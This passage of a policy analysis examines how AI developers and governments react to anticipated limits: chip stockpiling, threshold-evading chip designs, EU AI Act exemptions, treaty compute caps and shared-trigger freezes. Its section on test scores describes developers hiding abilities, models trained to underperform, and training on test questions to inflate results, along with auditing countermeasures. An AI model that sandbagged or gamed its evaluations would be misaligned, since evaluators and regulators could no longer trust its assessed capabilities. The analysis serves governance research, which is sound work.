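Such buying isn't automatic. After the United States loosened its controls in late 2025, buyers had good reason to think it might tighten them again. Yet in April 2026, Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a US congressional commission that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips, according to the US commerce secretary (*Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, 2026). Lohn explains that the Chinese government apparently preferred to build up its own chip industry, even if that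 meant shortages in the near term. Smugglers meanwhile brought in billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips, so some Chinese companies still wanted them. A government with its own reasons can therefore restrain a rush to buy that its companies would otherwise join.

### Dutch machines before the licences

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of the advanced ones. From September 2023 the Netherlands required a licence to export some of its more advanced models. ASML could keep shipping some of these for the rest of the year, but it said on 1 September that it was unlikely to get licences for Chinese customers from 1 January 2024, as Tech Wire Asia (2023) reports. Chinese chipmakers therefore had a date, and customs data show what they imported before it:

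| Period in 2023 | What China imported | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | Dutch lithography machines worth $2.58 billion | Up 64.8% |
| July to September | Lithography equipment from all countries | Nearly fourfold |
| November | 16 Dutch lithography machines worth $762.7 million | Up 1,050% |
| Whole year | Dutch lithography machines | Doubled |

The January to July figures come from a report described by Shen (2023), and the third-quarter figures from a Nikkei analysis cited in JW Insights' *China's import of chipmaking equipment surge 93% despite curbs*. The November count comes from Evertiq's *China's lithography imports from the Netherlands rise 1050%*, and the annual count from Hsiao's *China imports over 400 lithography machines from the Netherlands*. A single month's figure can be misleading, because each machine costs tens of millions of euros and a few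 deliveries can multiply the total.

Two comparisons give a rough sense of the surge in China's imports. In January 2023, ASML expected its sales to China to stay steady that year, but seven months of imports exceeded its forecast. In October, China's imports of all goods from the Netherlands rose by 29.5% even though its trade with the European Union as a whole was falling, according to the South China Morning Post. Sander Tordoir, an economist quoted in the Centre for European Reform's *China’s soaring Dutch imports signal stockpiling of ASML kit* (2023), attributed the surge to a buying spree "before the drawbridge gets pulled up".

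The expected limit very probably caused a good part of the 2023 surge, but certainly not all of it. Chinese companies were building many new factories, and their imports of all kinds of chipmaking equipment rose by 93% in the third quarter. ASML said it was mostly filling Chinese orders from 2022 and earlier, which it could do because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. If buyers had only moved purchases forward, sales should have dropped after the deadline, but ASML sold even more to China in 2024. Most of that was older equipment that it could still export, and buyers had reason to fear further limits by then.

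The Dutch government also ended its shipping period early. Around the end of 2023, it withdrew part of ASML's permission for the last shipments, which affected a small number of Chinese customers.

### Renting chips abroad before November 2026

Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips could still rent them over the internet from data centres in other countries, such as Malaysia. In January 2026 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that would let the Commerce Department regulate this. By early August the department was openly studying how Chinese firms rented Nvidia chips, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026). The bill and the study gave anyone following the subject reason to expect a limit.

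Reuters reported on 12 November that Chinese companies were trying to rent more chip capacity abroad before the rules changed. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI firms rush to secure Nvidia chip capacity* (2026), a major cloud provider had discussed locking in overseas chips, and some firms had contacted data-centre operators about reserving them. Traders in China's grey market had also begun stockpiling. The companies were acting because they feared that a scandal around Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, would give the bill momentum. The report is good evidence of what the companies intended, but it relies on three unnamed people, gives no quantities and describes discussions about reservations that may not have led to any, so it is poor evidence of what they did.

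Black-market prices are also hard to interpret. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, reported on 9 November that the price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had surged to $2.8 million. But Nvidia had just imposed a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers on its overseas cloud partners, so the price may have risen because supply fell.

The Commerce Department announced its rule on 15 November, and it took effect four days later. Exporters now need a licence to supply chips to any data centre worldwide that provides significant computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that data centres already serving such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or face restrictions on future exports. A Chinese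 company that reserved capacity on 12 November could count on it for only about three months. Stockpiling chips inside China was the safer choice, because chips already there are much harder to take back.

The rule offered almost no exemptions, and it appears to have slowed activity soon after it took effect. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks had paused loans for related projects. The cost of renting a B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.AI might have to delay its next flagship model until 2027. Its rival Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to grow from six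 months to a year or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Z.AI was already late because American companies had become better at stopping rivals from training on their models' answers.

Unlike the parties to a treaty, the rival had not agreed to any of these limits, which the United States imposed to slow it down. Buyers who expect to lose a supplier will stock up whatever they think of AI safety. The stockpiles show that AI companies pay attention to coming rules and can spend billions of dollars within months, but not that the same companies would rush to train models before a limit their own government had accepted.

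### Why the A800 stayed below the line

Nvidia also responded to the limits by redesigning its chips to stay below them. The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it had both a processing score of at least 4,800 and a rate of at least 600 gigabytes per second for exchanging data with other chips. The processing score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. The A100 met both conditions. It performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, and it exchanges data at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

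Nvidia left the A800's processor unchanged but cut the chip's data transfer rate to 400 gigabytes per second. The chip still exceeded the rule's processing threshold but fell below its data transfer threshold, so the rule did not apply. Nvidia later did much the same to its faster H100 and sold the result as the H800. The limit clearly caused the conduct in this case, since Nvidia had no other reason to make a good chip slower.

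The rule had some effect, because slower connections matter most in large training runs, where thousands of chips constantly exchange results. But programmers could work around much of the loss. DeepSeek trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s. By then the United States had dropped the data-exchange test, which Hetzner (2023) called a loophole in *Nvidia thought it found a way around U.S. export bans*. The new rule could not affect chips that Chinese companies already owned.

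Nvidia next produced the H20, which scored about 2,370, well under the limit, but the US government restricted it too in 2025. Each compliant chip had stayed legal for little more than a year. Customers could reasonably conclude that the next one would soon be restricted as well, so they had reason to order a year's supply at once. Designing chips to fit under a limit and stockpiling them therefore reinforced each other.

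Companies have reason to stay below a threshold when crossing it brings a burden, and to cross it when doing so brings a privilege. Suppose a rule imposes a cost of 8 on any company whose data centre has more than 100 units of computing power. A company that wants 110 units would lose 3 by building only 100, so it stops there and saves 5. A company that wants 200 would lose 40 by stopping at 100, so it builds all 200 and accepts the cost. Data centres therefore cluster just under the limit, leaving a gap just above it.

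Now suppose that reaching 100 units earns a privilege worth 8, such as a seat on a governing council. A company that wants 110 already qualifies, so it doesn't change its plans. A company that wants only 90 now builds 100, because the privilege is worth more than the 3 it wastes on the extra ten units. This leaves a gap just below the threshold in the amounts companies build. Whether a threshold brings a burden or a privilege, only companies fairly near it change their plans, though a larger burden or privilege affects companies farther away. Many real thresholds bring both, and companies weigh one against the other.

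The November 2026 rule gives companies a reason to adjust in the same way. It applies when a data centre provides Chinese companies with a combined score above 12 million. Nvidia's H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals about 760 H100s. An operator could try to stay below it by spreading a customer's work over several sites, so the rule adds together the scores of "linked" data centres that work as one. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider keeping the computers that serve Chinese customers separate from the rest. Companies may use this separation to try to stay under the limit, but after only a few weeks it is too early to say whether any have succeeded.

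### The EU AI Act and systems already on the market

The European Union's AI Act is the closest thing to a phased limit on AI developers themselves. It entered into force in August 2024, and its obligations take effect in stages until 2028. Article 111 sets out how the Act treats AI that was already on the market when an obligation began.

Since 2 August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, to document their models and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess serious risks. Under the Act as adopted, a model that was on the European market before that date has until 2 August 2027 to comply. A developer could therefore gain two years by releasing a model on 1 August 2025 instead of 3 August.

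The two extra years probably gave developers little reason to hurry, because a leading model rarely stays current that long and its developer has to comply for the successor anyway. OpenAI released an open model, gpt-oss, on 5 August 2025 and its flagship GPT-5 on 7 August, missing the cutoff by days. A company that valued the extra time would presumably have tried to release them a week sooner.

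Several developers released models that July, but they were releasing models in most months. Showing that the deadline caused a cluster would require comparing those weeks with the same weeks in other years, or models offered in Europe with models offered only elsewhere. The GPT-5 launch is weak evidence that the deadline didn't cause one.

The rules are more generous to older high-risk systems, which are used for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education, migration and biometric identification. The original Act exempted any that were on the market before 2 August 2026 until their design changed significantly, but those meant for public authorities had to comply by 2030 regardless. A private company that never changed its product significantly could keep the exemption indefinitely.

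The EU amended the Act in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to Cooley, the law took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk obligations were due to begin. Those obligations now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules, such as lifts and toys. The cutoff for the exemption moved with them. The independent guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* points out that the law did not roll back anything already in force, including the duties on general-purpose models.

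Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that, under the amendments, having one unit of a given type and model lawfully on the market before the cutoff is enough to exempt later units of the same type and model. Suppose a company plans to launch software for ranking job applicants in March 2028. If it sells a single copy in November 2027, it can probably go on selling the same version without meeting the high-risk rules. Companies have had 16 months' notice of the cutoff, the exemption has no fixed end for private users, and one early sale may secure it. These conditions all favour an early rush, so December 2027 will be a much better test of whether companies race ahead of limits than August 2025 was.

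The exemption also discourages companies from changing their products. Redesigning an old system to fix a safety fault could bring it under the full rules for the first time, so a developer may prefer to leave the fault in place. But AI products change often, and many buyers will want one that meets the current standard, so some companies will give up the exemption willingly.

A smaller concession shows how to give developers extra time without giving them much reason to race. The Act requires systems that generate text, images, audio or video to mark their output as artificial. Systems on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply, according to AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. The concession lasted four months and the final text appeared nine days before the cutoff, so developers had little to gain from rushing a release and hardly any time to do it.

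Postponing the high-risk rules also had drawbacks. The European Commission had proposed the delay in November 2025, so for most of a year companies could guess that the August 2026 deadline would slip. This gave them less reason to rush products out before the deadline, but equally less reason to prepare for it, and any company that did rush could have waited.

### Whether talk of a slowdown made anyone hurry

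The calls for pacing in 2026 raise the question of whether merely discussing limits can start a rush to get ahead of them. This is much harder to determine for training than for chips, because customs officers record imports of lithography machines, while a company can start a training run without telling anyone.

Developers were also already moving very fast. In testimony three months before the employees' statement of July 2026, Lohn described American companies racing to build the most capable systems "regardless of cost". If a company is already using every chip it can get, it can't respond to an expected limit by using more. A new data centre or a quick release after September is therefore weak evidence that a company was rushing to get ahead of limits, since it might well have done the same without any talk of them. A construction schedule brought forward after July, or an internal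 memo giving an expected limit as the reason for moving faster, would be much stronger evidence.

In March 2023 an open letter asked AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk signed it about two weeks after incorporating his own AI company, xAI, and critics accused him of wanting time to catch up. Whatever his motives, he wasn't hurrying to beat a limit, because he had set up xAI before the letter appeared and no government was close to imposing a pause.

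Among governments, the most suggestive case is the American rule on remote access, which took effect on the day that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The rule fits the motive that Amodei's argument gives Washington, which is to widen the American lead before agreeing to any limit, but talk of a slowdown did not start the process that led to it. The House passed its bill six months before the July statement, and the Commerce Department's review followed the release of a strong Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) presents the rule as a way to stop Chinese companies getting round existing export controls. Talk of a slowdown may still have made the rule more attractive to officials.

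Officials and executives have mostly said that they won't slow down unless others do, as Bessent did in September, not that they would speed up because a limit is coming. A government that only refuses to slow down alone might accept a limit once it could verify that its rival was also complying. Better inspections wouldn't remove a government's reason to rush ahead of a limit, because what it gains by rushing depends on when the limit starts and what it exempts.

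## What the thresholds in current AI proposals would reward

Several proposed AI treaties would ban training runs above a fixed amount of compute. The behavior such a ban rewards depends largely on whether the limit is below or above the frontier (the largest run anyone has completed). If the limit is below the frontier, some existing models are too big for anyone to train again under the ban, so developers benefit from having one before it starts. If the limit is above the frontier, nobody has a model that exceeds it yet, and every developer may keep training larger models up to the limit.

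### Four bans and a moving frontier

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for limiting AI development or verifying limits on it. Four of them set a maximum size for training runs. The lowest is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt progress towards superintelligence. Al Ramiah and colleagues, who want a global "pause button" for AI, set a limit ten times higher than MIRI's. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre) both set limits a thousand times higher than MIRI's.

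For comparison, the research group Epoch AI estimated that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4, which was released in July 2025.

| Proposal | Ban above | Monitoring or licence above | Grok 4's training run compared with the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 500 times the limit |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | None given | 50 times the limit |
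| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Half the limit |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Half the limit |

The two highest limits were above the frontier in mid-2025 but probably aren't any more. Outsiders can't be sure, because developers rarely publish their training compute. But Epoch AI found that the compute used to train leading models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, the largest runs would have passed 10²⁷ around the start of 2026 and would now be several times larger. A government that adopted either text unchanged today might ban new versions of models already in use.

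The same drift would affect negotiations. If talks last two years, the frontier grows by a factor of 16 to 25 at that rate, so a limit set at ten times the frontier when talks begin would be below it by the time governments sign. Developers could race past the limit during the talks and end up with models that nobody could copy afterwards.

Miotti and colleagues also cap how fast a computing cluster may run, at 10¹⁹ operations per second, which is roughly the combined speed of 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Aguirre's cap is ten times higher, at 10²⁰. At full speed, a cluster would need more than three years to perform 10²⁷ operations under Miotti and colleagues' cap and about four months under Aguirre's. The lower cap would therefore leave a developer little chance of racing up to the limit on a single cluster.

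A limit that stays above the frontier gives developers little reason to hurry beyond ordinary competition, because a run they postpone will still be legal next year. But developers may expect the limit to fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability drops by a factor of three each year, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that governments would have to keep lowering the threshold to cover the same dangers.

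The incentive to race depends on the pace of those reductions. If the limit falls to a third of its level each year, a developer that waits a year can build an equally capable model within the new limit, so it loses little by waiting. If governments leave the limit alone for years and then announce a tenfold cut, developers have a strong reason to train the largest legal model before the cut takes effect.

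### Models that nobody could build again

The MIRI draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP but let people keep using models trained before the treaty took effect, however large. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models were already above the limit in mid-2025. They exempt these models because developers have released many of them for download, so governments can't feasibly stop people from using them.

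Governments could still stop owners from substantially improving exempt models. The draft counts any further training of an older model as post-training, which has its own limit of 10²³ FLOP. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach that limit in about 17 minutes. Runs above 10²² FLOP also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, who could refuse an owner that tried to split a big upgrade into small ones. Owners could therefore barely improve their exempt models, whereas the nuclear-weapon states may improve their arsenals indefinitely under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

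The exemption would still be very valuable, because the ban might last for decades. Suppose a model earns 1 a month and a better one normally replaces it after ten months, so it is worth 10. If nobody may train a replacement for ten years, it could earn up to 120, though other exempt models would compete with it. Suppose also that its developer sees a one-in-five chance of a ban and would have to pay 15 to finish in time. The expected gain from hurrying is only 0.2 × 10 = 2 if the model is worth 10, but 0.2 × 120 = 24 if it is worth 120, which is enough to justify paying the 15.

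It could also do a lot of computation in a short time. In 30 days, 100,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed perform about 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times what the treaty would later allow.

The draft's ban on most research into better algorithms would make the advantage last longer. If algorithms kept improving threefold a year, a developer could match Grok 4 with a legal run after about 5.7 years, since 3^5.7 is roughly 500. Scher and colleagues have a good reason for the ban, because legal runs would otherwise eventually produce dangerous models, but it would also prevent latecomers from catching up with the exempt models.

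Scher and colleagues partly answer the worry about a rush. They want governments to act before anyone trains a dangerous model, because afterwards governments would have to control its use as well as further training. A developer whose last-minute model turned out to be plainly dangerous therefore couldn't count on keeping it in service, though a developer whose model fell a little short of that probably could.

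The draft also gives governments a reason to build up their AI industries. The United States and China would be the only initial members of the agreement's governing council, and each could veto its decisions. Scher and colleagues expect that other states with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" may join later. They give no figure for how much leverage is enough, but a government that wanted a seat could reasonably think that more chips and stronger models would help its case. A similar race to qualify for a status with unwritten terms may have contributed to India's anti-satellite test.

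A low limit also makes hidden chips more useful. At full speed, 1,000 H100s could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days but would need 32 years for 10²⁷. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites can reliably spot data centres with about 10,000 H100s or more, and that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They estimate that around a million of the world's AI chips may have no traceable owner. New chips are easier to track because very few factories can make them. A government that planned to cheat would therefore want to buy its chips and hide them before tracking began.

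### A staged route with no standstill

An appendix to the MIRI draft describes how governments might reach the treaty in six stages. Scher and colleagues present it as one possible path rather than a recommendation. In the first stage, the American and Chinese leaders issue a joint declaration and their governments begin sharing information. In the second, they notify each other of major training runs above an agreed size. In the third, they negotiate the ban and test ways to verify it, and in the fourth, the ban takes effect. The remaining stages are for solving the safety problems and then building superintelligence carefully.

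Nothing in the first three stages limits training. The appendix includes no standstill while governments negotiate, and no cutoff date earlier than the day the treaty takes effect. Developers would see the ban coming throughout the third stage, if not before, and could keep using every model they finished in that time. Advance notice of large runs would at least make a rush visible to the other government, which might embarrass the country that was rushing or persuade the other one to rush too.

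Scher and colleagues defend the stages with the usual political argument that governments can start before they are ready for a full ban. They also want the ban soon, because better algorithms and more widely available chips will make it harder to enforce. These aims conflict to some extent, since every stage that makes the ban easier to accept also gives developers more notice of it.

The preparations they recommend would make it harder to hide hardware at the last minute. Before the treaty starts, governments would locate large clusters of chips and begin monitoring them. On the first day, inspectors would go to the biggest data centres to stop anyone from smuggling chips out. However, a company could still use its declared hardware to train one last, very large model.

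### When one party's progress freezes everyone

The compute bans apply to each training run separately. Under a shared trigger, one party's progress stops everyone, so a party can control how much time its rival has left by speeding up or slowing down.

Suppose the leader scores 90 on tests and the follower scores 80, and everyone must freeze when anyone reaches 100. The leader gains 2 points a month and the follower gains 3. The leader reaches 100 after five months, when the follower is at 95, so the freeze preserves a gap of 5. If the leader speeds up to 5 points a month, it reaches 100 after two months. The follower is then at 86, and the freeze preserves a gap of 14.

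More generally, let L and F be the starting levels of the leader and follower, a and b their monthly gains, and T the trigger. As long as the leader gets there first,

final gap = (T − F) − b × (T − L) ÷ a.

The fraction (T − L) ÷ a is the number of months until the freeze. A faster leader makes that time shorter, which leaves the follower less time to catch up. The table shows what happens with other speeds and a higher trigger:

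| Leader's monthly gain | Follower's monthly gain | Trigger | Months until the freeze | Final gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 100 | 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 5 | 100 | 2 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 100 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 2 | 110 | 6.7 | 16.7 |

A leader whose lead is shrinking benefits from an early freeze. If the leader improves by 2 points a month and the follower by 3, the follower would draw level after ten months, but a freeze triggered at 100 comes first and keeps the leader ahead. If negotiators raise the trigger to 110, both reach it at the same time. A leader whose lead is growing prefers a later freeze, which leaves it further ahead. The parties may therefore disagree about where to set the trigger even if they agree about how dangerous AI is.

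The follower has a reason to hurry too. If it expects the leader to gain 5 points a month, it can keep the gap at the original 10 points by gaining 5 a month as well. The freeze then takes effect after two months instead of five, so everyone has three months less to prepare for AI at the level that worried the negotiators.

These examples treat the two speeds as independent, but followers often learn from leaders. AI Futures Project estimates that the United States is 4 to 8 months ahead of China and that much of China's progress comes from training on the answers of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. A sprint by the leader would therefore also speed up the follower. If the follower's gain rose from 3 to 4 points a month, the leader's sprint would leave a gap of 12 points instead of 14. The leader could avoid this by keeping its new models and methods secret,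 so a shared trigger may also reward secrecy.

It is unclear whether the American lead is growing. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that America's main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute as China. As AI takes over more research, that compute increasingly speeds up progress, because it can run more AI researchers and experiments at once. If that is right, Washington should prefer a late trigger and Beijing an early one.

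Parrack considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies kept theirs separate. If four American companies divided the nine units equally, each would have 2.25 units against China's one, a much smaller advantage. An American company might then see its own lead shrinking and want an early freeze, even though the country as a whole could outbuild China.

### Scoring too low and too high

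If a test score triggers the freeze, a party can also change when the freeze happens by changing its score. If the leader that gains 3 points a month against the follower's 2 hides 10 points of its progress, everyone freezes when its real level is 110, and it ends up 16.7 points ahead instead of 13.3. Even a developer with no interest in the final gap might understate its models' abilities so that it can keep working.

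A leader whose lead is shrinking would rather exaggerate its score. If it gains 2 points a month and the follower gains 3, its true score after three months is 96 and the follower's is 89. If it can persuade the testers at that point that it has reached 100, the race ends with a gap of 7 instead of 5. It might do this by training its model on the test questions. Testers who looked only for hidden abilities would miss such training.

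AI Futures Project suggests that auditors could detect understated abilities by giving models extra training to bring out hidden ones, and by using AI systems to search a company's research records for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. The group also recommends private test questions so that companies can't easily game the results. These would also help against exaggeration, since a company can't train on questions it hasn't seen.

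Some milestones are difficult to test. AI Futures Project is confident that aggressive limits would be worthwhile from about the milestone it calls Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than give up AI. Its members' median forecasts for this range from 2027 to 2030. But only the company really knows which it would choose, and it could keep a few hundred engineers on the payroll to create doubt about whether it has reached the milestone. The group acknowledges that AI may have passed even more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that it has passed this one.

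The conditional treaty that Scholefield and colleagues proposed in 2025 relies more on judgement. Developers above a compute threshold would have to accept audits of their models, security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Developers would have reason to stay just below the threshold, much as Nvidia designed the A800 to fall below US export limits, and developers above it would have reason to make their models look safe.

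The incentive depends heavily on which developers such a pause covers. If it stops only the developer that failed the audit, being first to a dangerous capability is a disadvantage, because rivals can catch up while the leader waits. If one failure stops every developer, a leader that was losing ground might be happy to fail, because the pause would preserve its lead.

### Plan A's late pause

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents a proposed deal, called Plan A, as a scenario. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence, which arrives in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox describe a pause in the mid-2030s at "top-expert-dominating AI", meaning AI that outperforms the best human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

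An argument for this very high threshold comes from AI Futures Project, which thinks extra time is most valuable late in the process, when moving too fast is most dangerous and AI systems are capable enough to help with safety research. But on its own, a late threshold would give developers years to race towards it.

Plan A removes much of the reward for doing so because one of its principles is a ban on rapid acceleration driven by automated AI research. 80,000 Hours lists the principles in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which accompanies an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario. In the shared-trigger example, if nobody could gain more than 3 points a month, the leader couldn't speed up to 5, and the gap would be at most 10 as long as the follower also gained 3.

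Developers would also have to publish the research from their frontier training centres, including architectures and training methods, and companies in several countries could reach a comparable level. If followers may use the leader's methods and keep going after it has paused, they eventually reach the same level, so getting there first brings very little advantage. Publication also gives companies less reason to look for better methods, because rivals could use the results too. AI Futures Project considers this weaker incentive a benefit.

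Chips could still be worth racing for. Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A limits growth through a cap-and-trade system for compute, which sets a total and lets holders buy and sell permits. The incentive to race then depends on who receives the first permits. If governments give them to whoever already owns chips, companies will want to buy as many chips as possible before the deal, much as Chinese refrigerant makers sold at a loss to win larger quotas.

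One commenter on AI Futures Project's launch post preferred heavily restricting the supply of compute while letting algorithms improve. The commenter thought this could in many cases delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years. Such restrictions would make existing chips scarcer, so they would reward stockpiling even more than Plan A might.

A country that expected the deal to collapse would also want to have the most chips when it did, even if it obeyed every rule until then. AI Futures Project worries that a long international slowdown would leave huge numbers of chips that nobody was using to develop better AI. If the agreement then broke down, their owners could use them all for this, and progress might be extremely fast. The group's answer is "mutually assured compute destruction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which each side can destroy what the other would need to win a renewed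 race. This could deter a breakout, but both governments would have to accept that a rival could destroy some of their most valuable property.

AI Futures Project's domestic proposals for the United States create milder versions of these incentives. One would let companies use an AI model for AI research only once nine months had passed since it finished training. A company that finished a month sooner could start using the model a month sooner, so it would have some reason to hurry. But a company that finished late would lose only the days by which it was late, whereas one that missed the start of a MIRI-style ban would lose the whole model. The group's stopgap pause could require companies to use all their compute to serve outside customers. The group acknowledges that companies might respond by generating large amounts of training data beforehand to use when the pause ended.

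### Promises that depend on rivals

Some restraint depends on what competitors do rather than on a measured threshold. Since 2026, Anthropic's scaling policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models, has made some of the company's restraint depend on its rivals. Anthropic's June statement about pausing set a similar condition. ABC News reports that the industry's September proposals also depended on collaboration and, to some extent, on government regulation. It adds that any of the leading companies could, in theory, slow down on its own at any time.

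A promise to stop if rivals stop gives nobody a reason to stop first. If three companies all make it, each may keep going while it waits for the others. The promise is still useful, because rivals who believe it and can check that it is kept know they won't lose ground by stopping. But a follower that is catching up may prefer to wait. In the shared-trigger example, a follower gaining 3 points a month against the leader's 2 could keep going for ten months, draw level, and then agree to pause.

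A company might instead promise to slow down only while it is clearly ahead. This avoids the problem of waiting for others, but a company that wants to slow down then has a reason to speed up first to gain a large lead, just as Amodei's argument gives Washington a reason to widen its lead. A reluctant company can also decide that its rivals are closer than they look, and may believe it, because it can't see their unreleased models.

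AI Futures Project recommends a similar condition for the American government. The United States would first limit risk to a level it could achieve alone, assuming that China did too little. If China then adopted similar rules, the United States could respond in kind, and if China sped up, the United States could relax its limit. China would have some reason to hold back, since more careful American companies would make it safer too. But if China rushed, the United States would too, and either government might mistake an ordinary new data centre for the start of a rush.

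The group hopes that risk assessments everyone trusts could turn the situation among companies into a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Companies could then reduce their risks a little at a time, each continuing only if the others did. The group concedes that this would be very fragile, because a single frontier company that resumed racing could lead all the others to do the same.

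## Whether a freeze locks in the leader

Parties that trusted one another to stop would still argue about who was ahead when they did. A freeze on AI development can preserve a gap in capability, which is the difference between the parties' best models on the day the freeze begins. It can also preserve a gap in the means to resume, which are the chips, staff and data that determine how fast each party can move once the freeze ends. Or it can preserve a privileged legal status written into the rules, like that of the NPT's five recognised nuclear-weapon states.

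A ban on large training runs stops everyone's models from improving, but each party can keep buying chips unless the agreement limits those too. Two countries with equally good models would appear equal during the ban, but the one with more chips would pull ahead once it ended. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at equal capability. At that rate, in the first year after a freeze, the American lab would make as much progress as its rival would in nearly 23 months.

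Trade policy can also widen the gap in chips during a training freeze. McGuire writes in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power this year as American firms. China can use far more than it produces, roughly a ninth of the American total by Parrack's figures, largely because Chinese companies also import, smuggle and rent foreign chips. If Washington cut off those supplies during a freeze, China would fall further behind in the computing power needed to resume training, even though the gap between the two countries' models stayed the same.

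### The follower's objection

Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China will not agree to slow down if the deal leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States must be ready to threaten trade restrictions, or "throttling", to get China to agree to a mutual deal.

China has objected to unequal limits for years. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 says that all countries, whatever their size or strength, have an equal right to develop and use AI, and it opposes using technological monopolies to hold others back. In 2020, when the American nuclear arsenal was many times larger than China's, the United States pressed China to join its nuclear talks with Russia. Fu Cong, then the Chinese foreign ministry's head of arms control, said China would gladly take part if the United States cut its arsenal to China's level.

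Chinese military writers have apparently been blunter. McGuire, who led US-China AI policy on President Biden's National Security Council, reports that leading strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. Beall wrote in Townhall in May 2026 that a counterpart in Beijing had similarly said nuclear coordination did not end well for the Soviets. Both accounts come from Americans who favour pressure on China, so they may overemphasise the harshest remarks, but they are consistent with what Beijing says in public.

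Beall's Chinese contacts complained first about export controls, then about limits on renting computing power abroad. McGuire recalls that the United States sent technical experts to the only government dialogue on AI safety under Biden, in 2024, while China sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. Chinese officials therefore seem to worry at least as much about access to the chips and computing power needed to catch up as about the current gap between models.

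A threat of throttling can make a follower accept a freeze without making second place more attractive. Suppose a government values drawing level at 100, a secure second place at 40 and falling far behind at 10. If it thinks that racing without a deal gives it an even chance of drawing level or falling far behind, racing is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 10 = 55, so it refuses the freeze. If the threatened restrictions would cut its chance of drawing level to a quarter, racing is worth only 32.5, so it signs. But if it later learns to make its own good chips and the chance returns to a half, it will want to leave the freeze.

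The threat also works only if the leader will hold back when the follower agrees. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that strong controls on AI chips "should not be up for negotiation", as quoted in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). If these controls stay in place whether or not China signs, China cannot escape them by signing.

### The leader's objection

American officials mostly object that a pause would give up the US lead. Treasury Secretary Bessent defended his refusal to pause in September by saying that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters", Axios reports. AI companies have made similar arguments. Anthropic's *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* says that democracies must lead in AI, that they have a substantial lead in compute, and that their main task is to avoid squandering it.

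Some Americans want a larger lead before the US negotiates with China. McGuire puts the present lead at eight months and thinks much tighter export controls could extend it to 18 or 24 months. He argues that China would then have little leverage but would be more likely to comply, because it would fear American AI and want even modest limits on it. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, attributes a similar plan, for a lead of up to two years, to unnamed "US policymakers". McGuire is a former official, so his article shows that people close to government hold this view, but it doesn't show that the government has adopted it.

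This strategy could produce a deal or a faster race. Mahmood describes the hope that Beijing will decide a lopsided deal now is better than an even more lopsided one later. But China could respond by spending more on its own chips, as it apparently did when it declined to buy the American chips that Washington had just allowed it to buy. Meanwhile, the United States would spend months or years extending its lead, with no limit on either side's most dangerous work.

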